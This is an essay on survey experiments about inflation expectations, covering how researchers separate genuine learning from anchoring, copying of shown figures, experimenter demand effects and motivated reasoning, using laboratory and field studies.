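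In advice studies, the adviser is often just another participant, while respondents in inflation surveys see a professional forecast or an official statistic. Copying should be more common when the source is clearly better informed, so the low rate of copying in advice studies may understate the rate in surveys.

### When the answer is one of the figures in the question

People also repeat numbers in laboratory problems where doing so is a mistake. The best known is the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1972. In a recent version, 25% of a city's cabs are green and 75% are blue. A cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness says it was green. In tests, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants must estimate how likely it is that the cab was green.

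The probability that the cab is green and the witness says so is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the probability that it is blue but the witness says green is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the witness says green, the probability that the cab is green is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%. People most often answer problems like this with the witness's reliability, here 80%, which ignores that most cabs are blue.

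*How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025) compares this version with an equivalent problem about urns. A computer picks urn A with 25% probability or urn B with 75% probability, then draws a ball from it. Urn A contains 80% green balls and urn B contains 20%. The ball is green, and participants estimate the probability that it came from urn A. The correct answer is again 57%, and participants earned a bonus if they came within five percentage points of it.

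Answers to the urn problem clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. Their average was 52%, which on its own looks like a slight underreaction to the green ball. But if half the participants had said 25% and half had said 80%, the average would have been 52.5%, so people who each use one figure and ignore the other can produce an average that looks like nearly correct reasoning.

Many more people answered at or around 80% in the cab problem than in the urn problem, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. Much of the difference came from people who gave the starting probability of 25% in the urn problem and the 80% figure in the cab problem.

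Bordalo and colleagues explain this by what people pay attention to. A witness's report draws attention to whether the report matches the cab, so people answer with the witness's accuracy. They tested this explanation by asking people how they had solved the problems and by changing what stood out. For example, making the signal more accurate increased the attention people paid to it and the share who answered with its accuracy. People who gave the Bayesian answer were more likely to have attended to both the base rate and the signal's accuracy.

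Both problems contained the same percentages, so a simple pull toward visible numbers can't explain the difference between them. The 80% is the probability that the witness says "green" if the cab is green. Participants may have confused it with the probability they were asked for, which is that the cab is green if the witness says so. A respondent who repeats an inflation forecast doesn't make this mistake, because the forecast is an estimate of the quantity the respondent was asked about.

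People can even cluster at a number that nobody showed them. When Bordalo and colleagues stated a problem in frequencies and asked a question that didn't mention the alternative hypothesis, many people multiplied the starting probability by the accuracy and gave the result as their answer, which would be 20% with the figures above. A cluster therefore shows that many people took the same shortcut, but not necessarily that they copied a number they were given.

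### Forecasts that equal the latest figure

The closest laboratory parallel to the inflation survey is *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024). Its 279 participants learned about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's stock price (or, for some participants, its revenue) grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation around both. Participants saw one month of a firm's growth. In the inference task, they gave the probability that the firm was good, and in the forecast task, they gave the growth they expected next month.

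The two tasks have the same correct answer. If a firm has a 60% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Suppose the two kinds of firm are equally common, the standard deviation of growth is 100, and participants see growth of 90. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the firm is good is then about 60%, so they should answer 60 in both tasks. Someone who ignores the growth figure says 50, someone who is certain the firm is good says 100, and someone who repeats the figure says 90.

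All of these shortcuts appeared in the data, but not equally often in the two tasks:

| Answer | Inference task | Forecast task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prior | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| 100 after good news, 0 after bad news | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Equal to the latest figure | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| None of these, and different in the two tasks | 61.8% | 45.2% |

(A few answers fit more than one description, and 3.3% of pairs gave the same answer in both tasks without fitting any of them.)

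About one forecast in eight exactly matched the latest figure, and more than one in five did not change. On average, participants adjusted too little in the inference task and too much in the forecast task. Fan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the different shortcuts participants used in the two tasks.

They suggest that people use whichever figure most resembles what they have to estimate. Last month's growth resembles next month's growth more than it resembles a probability. In another version with 86 participants, the firm's hidden quality was its long-run "profitability" and the signal was this month's profit. Copying rose to 18.3% when participants estimated profitability (the inference task) and to 26.9% when they estimated next month's profit (the forecast task). In a version with 60 participants, the forecast task asked for the probability that revenue would rise, and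 copying fell to 3.6%.

The allowed range of answers may explain part of these differences. A probability has to lie between 0% and 100%, but growth often fell outside that range. Given the distributions that Fan and colleagues used, more than half of the signals in the main experiment should have been below 0 or above 100, so participants could not have copied them as probabilities.

Comparing forecasts with estimates of the past avoids this difficulty. One group saw a firm's growth in the first month and forecast the second, while the other saw the second month's growth and estimated the first. The correct answers were the same, but 13.2% of answers copied the signal in the first group and 5.7% in the second. If the signal influenced people only because they had it in mind, it should have influenced both groups about equally. Participants seem to have treated it partly as a trend that would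 continue, even though the instructions warned them against this.

In another version, 100 people gave the probability that the firm was good and then forecast its growth with that probability still on the screen. Typing the same number again would have made their answers consistent, but their forecasts moved almost three times as far from the prior, on average, as their probabilities did.

Fan and colleagues also looked for copying outside the laboratory, using an American survey of professional forecasters going back to 1968. They calculated how far each forecast of economic growth had moved from the forecaster's previous forecast toward the latest growth figure. These weights had a clear spike around 0, meaning no change, and a much smaller one around 1, meaning the forecast matched the latest figure. Investors' forecasts of stock returns between 1998 and 2007 had spikes at both values.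 This evidence is weaker because the survey did not record investors' earlier forecasts, so Fan and colleagues substituted past stock returns.

In the laboratory and in these surveys, the number people copied was a past outcome. An inflation respondent who sees a professional forecast has a better reason to repeat it, because the forecasters have already adjusted for the noise in the latest figures. The forecast is also as similar as it can be to the number the question asks for. For both reasons, copying could be more common in survey experiments than in this experiment, where the rate was 11.9%.

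### Carroll's newspaper readers

A well-known macroeconomic model, from Carroll's (2001) *The Epidemiology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, assumes that households copy forecasts outright. Carroll compares news about inflation to a disease that people catch from a common source. Each quarter, every household has the same probability λ of reading a newspaper article with the latest professional forecast. Households that read the article adopt its forecast, and the rest keep the last one they read.

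To turn this into an equation that he could estimate, Carroll assumed that newspapers print a forecast for the next year and that households see no reason for underlying inflation to change after that. A household that reads nothing this quarter can then carry its old figure forward. The average expectation is:

average now = λ × latest professional forecast + (1 − λ) × average last quarter

In the version he published in 2003, Carroll estimated λ for inflation at about 0.27 for American households. On this estimate, 27% of households hold the latest forecast, about 20% last quarter's, about 14% the one before that, and so on. A household updates once every 3.7 quarters on average. If everyone expected 6% and the professional forecast fell to 2% and stayed there, the average expectation would be 4.9% after one quarter and 3.1% after a year.

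We can't tell from the equation whether anyone copies a forecast, for the same reason that we couldn't tell the samples of ten apart by their average. If every household read every article and moved 27% of the way to the forecast each quarter, the average would follow the same path. But after the first quarter, Carroll's households would say either 2% or 6%, while these households would all say 4.9%.

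Carroll also looked at how much households disagree. Their disagreement changed over time roughly as the model predicts, but it was larger than the model predicts. He also found that household expectations were closer to professional forecasts when newspapers covered inflation more heavily. That fits people reading forecasts and adopting them, but it would also happen if they moved only part of the way toward them.

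Data on individual households are less favourable to Carroll's account. Pfajfar and Santoro (2013), in *News on Inflation and the Epidemiology of Inflation Expectations*, used the University of Michigan's survey of consumers to study how people change their expectations. Most of those who updated did not move toward the professional forecasters' average. They also found little connection between news about inflation, how often people updated and how accurate they were, and concluded that the evidence supports Carroll's account weakly at best.

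Most people who updated moved away from the average professional forecast or stayed as far from it as before. A household could have adopted an unusual forecast quoted in a newspaper, and a comparison with the average would not show this, but it is unlikely to explain why most people's updates brought them no closer. Carroll's equation may describe the average expectation well even though few households behave as in his model.

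In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer finds that individual respondents in the Michigan survey and in two surveys of professional forecasters underreact to new information when they revise their expectations. This could mean that people typically move part of the way toward the new information, or that some adopt it and others ignore it.

In an information provision experiment, the researcher chooses the number people see, so the researcher can count how many repeat it. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which number a household has seen.

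### What confuses the count

Even in an experiment, a count of exact matches includes people who didn't adopt the number and misses some who did. Rounding is the most obvious reason. A respondent who starts at 3% and gives a 2% forecast a weight of 0.7 arrives at 2.3%. If she answers in whole numbers, she says 2% and looks like an adopter. More generally, someone who rounds to the nearest whole number will appear to have copied a whole-number signal whenever:

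(1 − weight) × size of the gap < 0.5

If people give the signal a weight of 0.7 and round their answers to the nearest whole number, anyone who starts within about 1.7 points of the signal will appear to copy it. Coarser rounding produces more of these apparent copies. In the main experiment by Fan and colleagues, 86% of the inference answers were multiples of five. If people round to the nearest five and the signal is a multiple of five, the same weight produces an apparent copy from anyone who starts within about 8.3 points of it.

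Rounding can also make people who move slightly look the same as people who don't move at all. Someone who shifts from 6% to 5.7% says 6% again, so the model classifies her as declining the advice. If the advice shifted everyone's expectations slightly, most people could therefore appear to have ignored it.

Another difficulty is that people often give round numbers anyway. If the forecast is 2%, some people would have answered 2% the second time without seeing it. Researchers can estimate how many with a control group. If 10% of the control group and 30% of the treatment group answer 2%, the forecast accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. Using a less round figure such as 2.3% makes accidental matches rarer, but researchers would then miss anyone who adopts the figure but rounds it to 2%.

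In the experiment on firms, every signal was a multiple of ten. When the signal was 100, an answer of 100 could mean either that someone had repeated the signal or that they were certain the firm was good.

People who already agree with the signal present a different problem. A respondent who expected 2%, hears 2% and says 2% has both adopted the forecast and kept her old answer. Her perception gap is zero, so her weight is undefined (zero divided by zero). If two of ten respondents start at 2% and never change their answers, and one of the other eight adopts the forecast, three people end at 2% but only one moved there. Dropping the two who started at 2% fixes the count for the others but removes the best-informed respondents.

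Small gaps between the starting estimate and the number shown cause nearly as much trouble. Someone who starts at 2.5%, sees 2% and answers 2% has a weight of 1, even if she was only rounding to a whole number. If she answers 1.5%, her weight is 2. Himmelstein's model has no category for weights above 1, and a researcher who treats them all as 1 adds people to the spike who didn't answer with the number they saw.

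Some exact matches are rational, for example when a respondent thinks the forecasters know everything she knows about inflation. A count of exact matches also leaves out anchored respondents who move only part of the way to the number they were given.

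## Tests that separate learning from the pull of the number

Researchers try to tell learning, anchoring and the wish to please the interviewer apart by changing the experiment so that only some of these explanations still predict an effect:

| Change to the experiment | If people learned | If the number pulled their answers | If they wanted to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a number with no bearing on the question | No movement | Movement toward it | Little movement, since nobody seems to want any |
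| Repeat the question months later | The change lasts as well as other beliefs do | The change has gone | The change has gone |
| Ask about a related quantity | It moves too | It stays put | It stays put, unless they guess the link |
| Ask for an answer in words | The answer changes | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |

These predictions depend on assumptions, such as that anchoring is brief, and some experiments give reasons to doubt them.

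### An irrelevant number

In their American experiment, Cavallo and colleagues gave 788 people a placebo number instead of information about inflation. They said they wanted to know how comfortable people were with questions about price changes, and asked them to judge by eye how much the price of an unnamed product had risen. A table showed the price as $9.99 on January 1, 2012 and $10.99 a year later, a rise of about 10%.

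The price of an invented product is no evidence about inflation, so a Bayesian should ignore it. Respondents gave it a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.84 for official statistics. They were also 4.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to expect inflation of exactly 10%.

Exact copying explains only part of that weight. On average, people thought past inflation had been about 5%, so the 10% placebo was about five points higher. Roughly three quarters of any change in perceived past inflation carries over to expected future inflation, so a weight of 0.23 implies that the average expectation rose by about 0.9 points. If the extra people who answered 10% would otherwise have said 5%, they added only about 0.24 points to the average. The rest probably came from people who moved part of the way toward 10%.

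Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) report a larger test, run in 2018, in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*. They randomly assigned nearly 20,000 Americans to a control group or one of eight treatment groups. The placebo group read that the US population had grown by 2% over the previous three years. Another group read that the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, so the two groups saw the same number with different meanings.

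The placebo lowered the average inflation expectation by 0.22 percentage points relative to the control group, while the inflation target lowered it by 0.99. Coibion and colleagues describe the placebo's effect as very mild evidence of anchoring.

When they compared people's second answers with their first, the placebo looked stronger. Each extra point in the first answer added 0.66 points to the second in the control group, 0.43 in the placebo group and 0.22 in the group that saw the target. Compared with the control group, the slope was 34% lower in the placebo group and 67% lower in the target group. By this measure, which Weber and colleagues also use, people gave the placebo half the weight they gave the target.

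The averages give a different weight. The control group's second answers averaged about 3.9%, compared with 2.5% for the first, probably because the first question asked for probabilities and the second for a single figure. The placebo was thus 1.9 points below the answer people would otherwise have given, and a fall of 0.22 closes only 12% of that distance. The same calculations for the groups that saw real information about inflation give:

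| Number shown | Change in average expectation | Weight from the slopes | Weight from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth, 2% | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Federal Reserve's inflation target, 2% | −0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Inflation over the past year, 2.3% | −1.03 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Federal Reserve's inflation forecast, 1.9% | −1.07 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The two methods give similar estimates for real information, but their estimates for the placebo differ by a factor of nearly three. Someone distracted by a fact about population may give a second answer that is less closely related to her first, without being drawn to 2%. That would flatten the line but hardly change the average, so 0.12 is probably the better estimate of the pull.

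Three months later, the placebo group's answers followed their original expectations more closely than the control group's did (a slope of 0.47 versus 0.27), which neither learning nor anchoring predicts.

Roth and Wohlfart (2019), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, studied how people respond to recession forecasts. Haaland and colleagues list them among the researchers who have used irrelevant numbers to gauge anchoring.

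### Does a placebo measure the same pull as a forecast?

If a placebo and a relevant number anchor people equally strongly, we can use the placebo to work out how much people learned. The total weight is w = r + τ × (1 − r), where r is the Bayesian weight and τ is the anchoring weight. With a total weight of 0.84 on the statistics and a τ of 0.23, r is 0.79. Removing the anchoring would therefore lower the response by only 6%, from 0.84 to 0.79, because anchoring affects just the part of the gap that remains after learning.

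However, the placebo may exaggerate the pull. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that some people know so little about inflation that they use even an invented price rise as a benchmark. A respondent might also assume that a researcher would choose a typical price rise. She would then be treating the number as evidence, and her r would be above zero. A table of prices in a survey about prices is harder to recognize as uninformative than a wheel of fortune.

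A placebo may also understate the pull of a forecast. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* describes the theory of selective accessibility, in which people first consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, and this brings to mind supporting facts that then influence their estimate. Someone who reads that forecasters expect 2% inflation naturally considers whether inflation will be 2%, but reading about population growth gives them no reason to. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, whereas the population placebo involved no such comparison.

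The pull may also depend on who sees the number. In Coibion and colleagues' survey, the placebo lowered average expectations by 0.31 points among women and 0.06 among men, while the inflation target lowered them by 1.27 and 0.47. Coibion and colleagues suggest that men respond less to information because they are more confident in their beliefs about inflation. The placebo estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between women and men, but they fit the idea that unsure people both learn more and anchor more.

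A single τ can't apply everywhere. The students in Wiswall and Zafar's study closed only 8% of the gap between their expected earnings and the average they saw, less than the 23% that Cavallo and colleagues found for a meaningless number. A researcher who wants to correct for anchoring therefore needs a placebo in the same survey, with a similar number and question.

### Asking again months later

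Cavallo and colleagues preferred another test, repeating the question once any anchoring should have worn off. They interviewed 1,073 of the Americans again after two months and 1,320 of the Argentines after four, without giving them new information or reminding them of what they had seen.

Any belief may change in two months, so the researchers had to allow for normal change. In the first American survey, each extra percentage point of perceived past inflation was associated with 0.81 extra points of expected inflation. Two months later, each point of that original perception was associated with only 0.44 extra points, or 54% as much. A belief that people had learned from the statistics should also have kept 54% of its original effect.

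The effect of the statistics fell much further. At first, expectations moved by about 0.65 points for each point of gap between the statistics and a person's belief (a weight of 0.80 on the statistics times a pass-through of 0.81 to expected inflation). Two months later, the effect was 0.16 points (0.36 × 0.44), or 24% of the original. Dividing 24% by the expected 54% gives 45%, which Cavallo and colleagues take as the share of the learning that is genuine.

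We can get the same result by comparing the weights directly, since they already allow for turnover:

| Information | Weight at first | Weight in the follow-up | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics, United States | 0.80 | 0.36 | 45% |
| Product prices, United States | 0.70 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Product prices, Argentina | 0.46 | 0.21 | 46% |

The placebo no longer had a detectable effect in the American follow-up, which Cavallo and colleagues see as a sign that the method removes spurious learning. The main comparison between the countries held after the correction, with Argentines still giving product prices less weight than Americans did.

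But the two tests lead to different conclusions about how much people learned. The placebo suggests that anchoring contributed little to the response to the statistics, while the follow-up suggests that more than half of the response was spurious. Some of the difference could arise because people wanted to please the interviewer or avoid looking ignorant, and the placebo, an exercise about an unnamed product, gave them no obvious way to do either. Forgetting could also explain some of the difference.

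### Real learning also fades

The turnover correction assumes that people retain a figure they read once in a survey as well as their own views. That seems unlikely. A respondent's sense that inflation is about 6% may come from years of shopping, and she will go on shopping after the survey, but she may never see the official figure again.

Coibion and colleagues found direct evidence of forgetting. Before showing anyone the Federal Reserve's inflation target, they asked participants what they thought it was. The average answer was 3.4%, so if everyone in the group that saw the 2% target had remembered it, that group's average belief would have fallen by about 1.4 points. Three months later, it was only 0.34 points lower than the control group's. After six months, there was no clear difference.

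Most of these people presumably accepted the figure when they read it, since it answered a factual question. Three months later, about a quarter of the correction remained. The effect on their inflation expectations faded at a similar rate, from 0.99 to 0.33 points. This fading doesn't show that they had only pretended to change their minds.

Roth and Wohlfart explain their own results similarly. They interviewed 1,124 Americans in full-time work and reached 737 of them again two weeks later. By then, the learning rate for the chance of a recession had fallen to about 40% of its original level. They attribute the fall to imperfect memory or to news people had received in the meantime.

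Haaland and colleagues collected follow-up results from other studies, and they vary enormously:

| Belief | Number shown | Rate at first | Later rate | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' inflation expectations | Professional forecast or central bank target | 0.66 | 0 | 6 months | 0% |
| Government debt relative to GDP | The actual figure | 0.62 | 0.21 | 4 weeks | 34% |
| Chance of a recession | One professional's forecast | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2 weeks | 41% |
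| Growth in house prices | Whichever source the person preferred | 0.38 | 0.17 | 4 months | 45% |
| Growth in house prices | Past growth in house prices | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2 months | 72% |
| Own earnings rank in a city | Official statistics, tailored to the person's income | 0.87 | 0.63 | 5 weeks | 72% |
| Living costs in a city | Official statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 5 weeks | 85% |
| Firms' inflation expectations | What other firms think their peers expect | 0.88 | 0.82 | 3 months | 93% |

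The lowest and highest figures both come from firms in New Zealand, so differences between countries can't explain the range. The length of the delay can't explain it either, because the effect of the recession forecast faded more in two weeks than the effects of some other figures did in two or three months. The studies calculate their rates in different ways, and not all of them allow for ordinary turnover. Sampling error matters too. In the study with the highest figure, another learning rate rose from 0.31 to 0.39 over the three months.

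People may remember figures that matter to them. They have more reason to remember the cost of living in a city than the ratio of government debt to GDP. If so, the table measures the usefulness of the information at least as much as anchoring.

### Anchoring can last

The follow-up test also relies on the assumption that anchoring fades quickly. Cavallo and colleagues write that it is "by definition, very short-lived", and Haaland and colleagues recommend follow-up surveys for the same reason. Laboratory evidence supports this assumption less than one might expect.

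Research on how long anchoring lasts goes back at least to *The durability of anchoring effects* (Mussweiler, 2001). Studies of general-knowledge questions have found that an anchor can still influence answers a week later, even if people did not give an estimate when they first saw it. In contrast to Mussweiler's result, *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* (Blankenship et al., 2008) reports an experiment with a similar design in which the effect was weaker after a week than immediately. The effect did not last when people had to do another mentally demanding task while they considered the anchor, which suggests that an anchor lasts longer if people think about it.

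Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, followed people for up to eight weeks. In one experiment, 150 students each drew a random number from 0 to 99, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six products, such as a humidifier, and then gave the most they would pay for each. Every student had a 5% chance of having to carry out one of these decisions with real money, which gave them a reason to answer carefully.

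Each extra dollar in the random price raised the amount participants would pay by 24 cents on the first day and by 12 cents when Yoon and Fong asked again four or eight weeks later. A number that everyone knew was random therefore kept half its effect, a larger share than Roth and Wohlfart's recession forecast kept after two weeks. Most of the decline happened in the first week, and the effect was fairly stable after that.

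Only 41 of the 146 students who tried could remember the number, and those 41 were no more influenced by it than the others, so the students were not simply recalling it. In a second experiment, with 628 people recruited online, Yoon and Fong asked some participants only whether they would buy at the random price, then waited a week before asking for the most they would pay. The random price influenced them about as much as it did people who had already named an amount on the first day, so a wish to be consistent with earlier answers can't explain why the effect lasted.

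These results are about how much people value a product, which has no correct answer that they could later read in the news. People hear about inflation more often, and the effect of an arbitrary number may fade faster when other information competes with it. The two placebos are the best evidence on whether it does. Neither had a detectable effect in the follow-up surveys, but the three-month data can't rule out that the whole effect survived. Coibion and colleagues estimated that their placebo still lowered expectations by 0.10 points after three months, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.27 to an increase of 0.08. That interval includes the original reduction of 0.22. By six months, we can rule out that the whole effect had survived.

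Forgetting makes the genuine share look too small, and lasting anchoring makes it look too large. Let g be the true genuine share of the first response. Let k be how well newly learned information lasts compared with people's other beliefs, and let d be the same for anchoring. The follow-up then measures:

measured share = g × k + (1 − g) × d

Cavallo and colleagues assume that k is 1 and d is 0, so the measured share equals g. Other assumptions give very different answers when the measured share is 45%:

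| How well learning lasts (k) | How well anchoring lasts (d) | True genuine share (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 21% |

Inflation surveys suggest that k is below 1, because people forget facts they have been told, and that d is close to 0, because the placebos had little lasting effect. If so, 45% is more likely to be too low than too high. The follow-up and the placebo test agree if new information lasts about half as well as people's other beliefs.

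### Asking about something related

A researcher can also test for learning right away by asking about a second quantity that should change if the first belief has changed. Cavallo and colleagues used the interest rate that people expected over the next year. In the United States, people who expected inflation to be one percentage point higher also expected interest rates to be about 0.3 points higher. So if the statistics convinced someone that inflation would be one point lower, she should also expect interest rates to be about 0.3 points lower. If she only repeated the inflation figure, her answer about interest rates should not change.

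Cavallo and colleagues calculated the weight on each kind of information again, this time from people's interest-rate answers:

| Information | Weight from inflation answers | Weight from interest-rate answers | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics, United States | 0.84 | 0.31 | 37.5% |
| Product prices, United States | 0.69 | 0.50 | 72.5% |
| Product prices, Argentina | 0.49 | 0.47 | 95% |

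Cavallo and colleagues average the two American figures to get 55%, which is close to the 47% average from the follow-up. The estimates are so imprecise that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 0.31 for official statistics is not quite significant even at the 10% level, and the Argentine data are consistent with a genuine share of only 50%. It is also not obvious why the genuine share should be twice as large for six supermarket products as for official statistics.

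The test can miss real learning if people don't connect the two quantities. Roth and Wohlfart found that a more pessimistic recession forecast raised people's estimated chance of losing their job and not finding another. It did not lower their inflation expectations, although inflation has fallen in most recessions. If the researchers had asked only about inflation, they might have concluded that nobody had really changed their mind about the recession.

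People may also link unemployment and inflation differently from economists. Coibion and colleagues showed one group the latest unemployment rate, which was 3.9% or 4.1% depending on the month. The average respondent had thought it was 6.3%. Many economic models associate lower unemployment with higher inflation, but the group that saw the rate lowered their inflation expectations by 0.33 points. They seem to see unemployment and inflation as two symptoms of a bad economy.

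The fall in inflation expectations is also evidence against a simple pull toward the number shown. The unemployment figures were above people's first inflation expectations, which averaged 2.5%, and about equal to the control group's second answers, which averaged 3.9%. Anchoring would therefore predict a rise from the first answers, or no difference from the control group. The fall suggests that people responded to what the figures meant.

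Anchoring can also affect answers to a related question. Someone who has just seen an inflation rate of 1.5% might give a lower expected interest rate because 1.5 is still on her mind. The risk is greater when both answers are percentages of a similar size. It is less of a worry in Cavallo and colleagues' experiment, because the placebo did not significantly affect Americans' interest-rate expectations.

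Comparing different groups of people avoids some of these problems. Roth and Wohlfart showed people a forecast that put the chance of a recession at either 5% or 35%, then asked how likely they were to lose their own job. Someone who just had 35 in mind might give a higher figure for both the recession and the job loss. But expectations about job loss changed most among people with more to fear from a recession, such as those who had been unemployed before or worked in industries that suffer most in downturns. A pull toward 35 would produce this pattern only if these people were also easier to anchor.

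In the same experiment, graduates gave the forecast less weight when they were more confident in their own estimate, as Bayes' rule requires. People without a degree gave it about the same weight however confident they were, which looks less like careful learning. A constant pull toward the number would produce this result, and so would a rule of thumb such as always moving a third of the way toward it.

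### Changing the scale, or asking for words

If people repeat a number because it is the easiest answer to give, they should find this harder when the question needs a different kind of answer. A researcher could tell people that inflation will be 2% and then ask what a basket of goods that costs $100 today will cost in a year. People who understood the forecast would say $102, but those who only remembered the 2 could not answer by repeating it.

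The question people answer after seeing the signal has to use a different scale from the signal. Coibion and colleagues ask first for probabilities and then for a single percentage, which makes it harder for people to repeat their first answer but no harder to repeat the percentage they have just read.

Haaland and colleagues also recommend collecting answers in words, which they consider "naturally immune to numerical anchoring". Roth and Wohlfart asked people whether their family would be better or worse off in a year, a question people can't answer by copying a number such as 35%. Those who had become more pessimistic about a recession gave gloomier answers. Roth and Wohlfart also asked again about the chance of a recession after about ten minutes of other questions, and people still gave the forecast about a third of the weight.

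Asking people to answer in words rules out copying the number, but not necessarily anchoring. If seeing 2% reminds someone of all the prices that have hardly changed, she might honestly believe that inflation will be low, and she would say so in words as readily as in numbers. The test would count this as learning, even though her belief had moved further than the evidence justifies. The method in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* depends on anchors changing beliefs in some way like this.

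Yoon and Fong mention another theory, that an anchor changes only how people use the response scale. Someone who has just thought about a large number may regard 5% as small and give a higher figure to express the same belief. This effect would disappear if people answered on a different scale. So if an anchor shifts people's answers in percentages but not in words, it has changed their answers without changing their beliefs. If it shifts both, we still have to find out whether the change was justified.

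Researchers also can't calculate a learning rate from answers in words, because one person's "slightly higher" may be another person's "much higher". Such answers can show that beliefs moved in the right direction but not whether they moved too far.

### Pleasing the interviewer

A respondent may give the answer she thinks the researcher wants, which social scientists call an experimenter demand effect. The result can look like anchoring, but it has a different cause and different remedies. She can do this as easily in words as in numbers, and she may also adjust her answers to related questions if she can guess what the study is about.

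de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed measuring the effect by exaggerating it. In a "demand treatment", the researchers tell some participants outright that they expect people who see these instructions to answer in a particular way. If even an open request hardly changes the answers, a vague guess about the researcher's wishes should change them less. Roth and Wohlfart used such treatments with their recession questions, and Mummolo and Peterson used them in political science. According to Haaland and colleagues, both found that people responded only moderately.

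Other evidence also suggests that the problem is limited. Participants asked what a study is about usually give vague and varied guesses, so a wish to please is unlikely to push them all the same way. In a study of light-bulb purchases, Allcott and Taubinsky found no sign that people who are good at adjusting their behaviour to what others expect responded more to information. Haaland and colleagues still warn that demand effects could be larger on sensitive subjects, where participants may care more about what the researcher thinks.

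Coibion and colleagues had a further safeguard against demand effects, because the market research company Nielsen ran their survey and did not tell people that it was for academic research. They also argue that demand effects can't easily explain why their treatments had similar relative effects three months later. Their estimates give this argument little support. A Federal Reserve policy statement at first lowered inflation expectations by 1.19 points, nearly three times the 0.44-point reduction from a *USA Today* article about the same decision. Three months later the reductions were nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.12 points.

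People may recognise an ordinary follow-up survey, remember what the researchers seemed to want, and still answer to please them. Haaland and Roth suggest disguising the second survey as an unrelated study. They used a different consent form, asked for people's personal details again, and began with questions on other subjects. This reduces the wish to please more than an ordinary follow-up does, but people still have time to forget what they learned.

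Demand treatments also don't detect one motive on Cavallo and colleagues' list, the wish not to seem ignorant. A person who has just read the official inflation rate may treat the next question as a test of whether she was paying attention. She would then repeat the figure even if she didn't care what the researcher hoped to find, so telling her what the researcher expects would not reveal her motive.

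## Motivated reasoning as a rival explanation

Suppose the respondent who expects 6% inflation has bank savings that inflation would erode. A forecast of 2% is good news for her, and she may accept it readily because she would like it to be true. Her answer would then be close to 2%, as it would be under anchoring. Her response to bad news would help distinguish the two explanations. Under anchoring, she would move toward a high forecast as strongly as toward a low one, while under motivated reasoning she would resist the high one.

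### Comparing good news with bad

Suppose she expects 6% and the interviewer shows her a forecast of either 2% or 10%. If she is anchored and closes 70% of any gap, she answers 3.2% after the low forecast and 8.8% after the high one. If she is motivated, she might still answer 3.2% after the low forecast, which is welcome, but close only 30% of the gap after the unwelcome high forecast and answer 7.2%.

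In a whole sample, a researcher can let the learning rate differ between the two kinds of news:

change = β₁ × treatment × gap + β₂ × treatment × gap × welcome + other terms + error

Welcome is 1 if the signal is better news than the person expected and 0 if it is worse. The other terms are a constant, the three variables on their own, and their remaining pairs. The learning rate is β₁ for unwelcome signals and β₁ + β₂ for welcome ones. If everyone has the same r and τ, β₂ is zero. In the motivated example, β₁ is 0.3 and β₂ is 0.4. A regression without Welcome would give a single learning rate of 0.5 for both kinds of signal.

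Researchers can't always tell which signals are welcome. Inflation hurts savers but helps people with large fixed-rate mortgages. If a researcher assumes that everybody wants low inflation, a forecast counts as welcome to everyone who expected higher inflation than it predicts. Those people may also be less sure of their answers, which would raise r and produce a positive β₂ without any wishful thinking. Choosing the signal at random, or showing the same signal to people with opposite wishes, is safer. People often have opposite wishes about politics, which is one reason so much of this research is about it.

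### A Bayesian can look like a wishful thinker

People may also respond unequally to good and bad news because they think the source is biased. Suppose our respondent expects 6% inflation, believes the forecasters overstate it by two points, and has an r of 0.5. If they forecast 2%, she reads it as 0% and answers 3%, which closes three quarters of the gap between her expectation and the forecast. If they forecast 10%, she reads it as 8% and answers 7%, which closes only one quarter. Someone who trusted the forecasters but hoped for low inflation could give the same answers.

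The regression handles this case correctly if people's gaps vary enough. Her change is always half the gap minus one point, so the learning rate is 0.5 for both kinds of news and the subtracted point goes into the treatment term.

Comparing how far people move on good and bad news is not a reliable test for motivated reasoning when they suspect the source of misreporting in one direction only. For example, a newspaper might always report that the party it supports is ahead when that is true, and report the same thing half the time when the party is behind. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at 50% should give the party a 67% chance of being ahead after the report "ahead", and no chance after the report "behind". If she supports the other party, she moves 17 points on bad news and 50 points on good news, even though she is following Bayes' rule.

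Researchers therefore need to know what people believe about the source, or use a source that nobody has reason to suspect, such as a computer drawing balls from an urn.

### News about oneself and news about money

The best-known evidence for a good-news effect comes from experiments in which people learn about themselves. Eil and Rao found in 2011 that people responded more to good news than to bad news about their own looks, but not about their own IQ (recounted in Barron, 2020, *Belief updating*). Möbius and colleagues also found a stronger response to good news. People in neither experiment gave extra weight to evidence that agreed with what they already thought, so a general preference for confirming evidence doesn't explain the results.

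The experimenter can't assign looks or intelligence at random, which weakens experiments like these. People with high ability are more likely to receive good news about it, and they may also update differently from everyone else.

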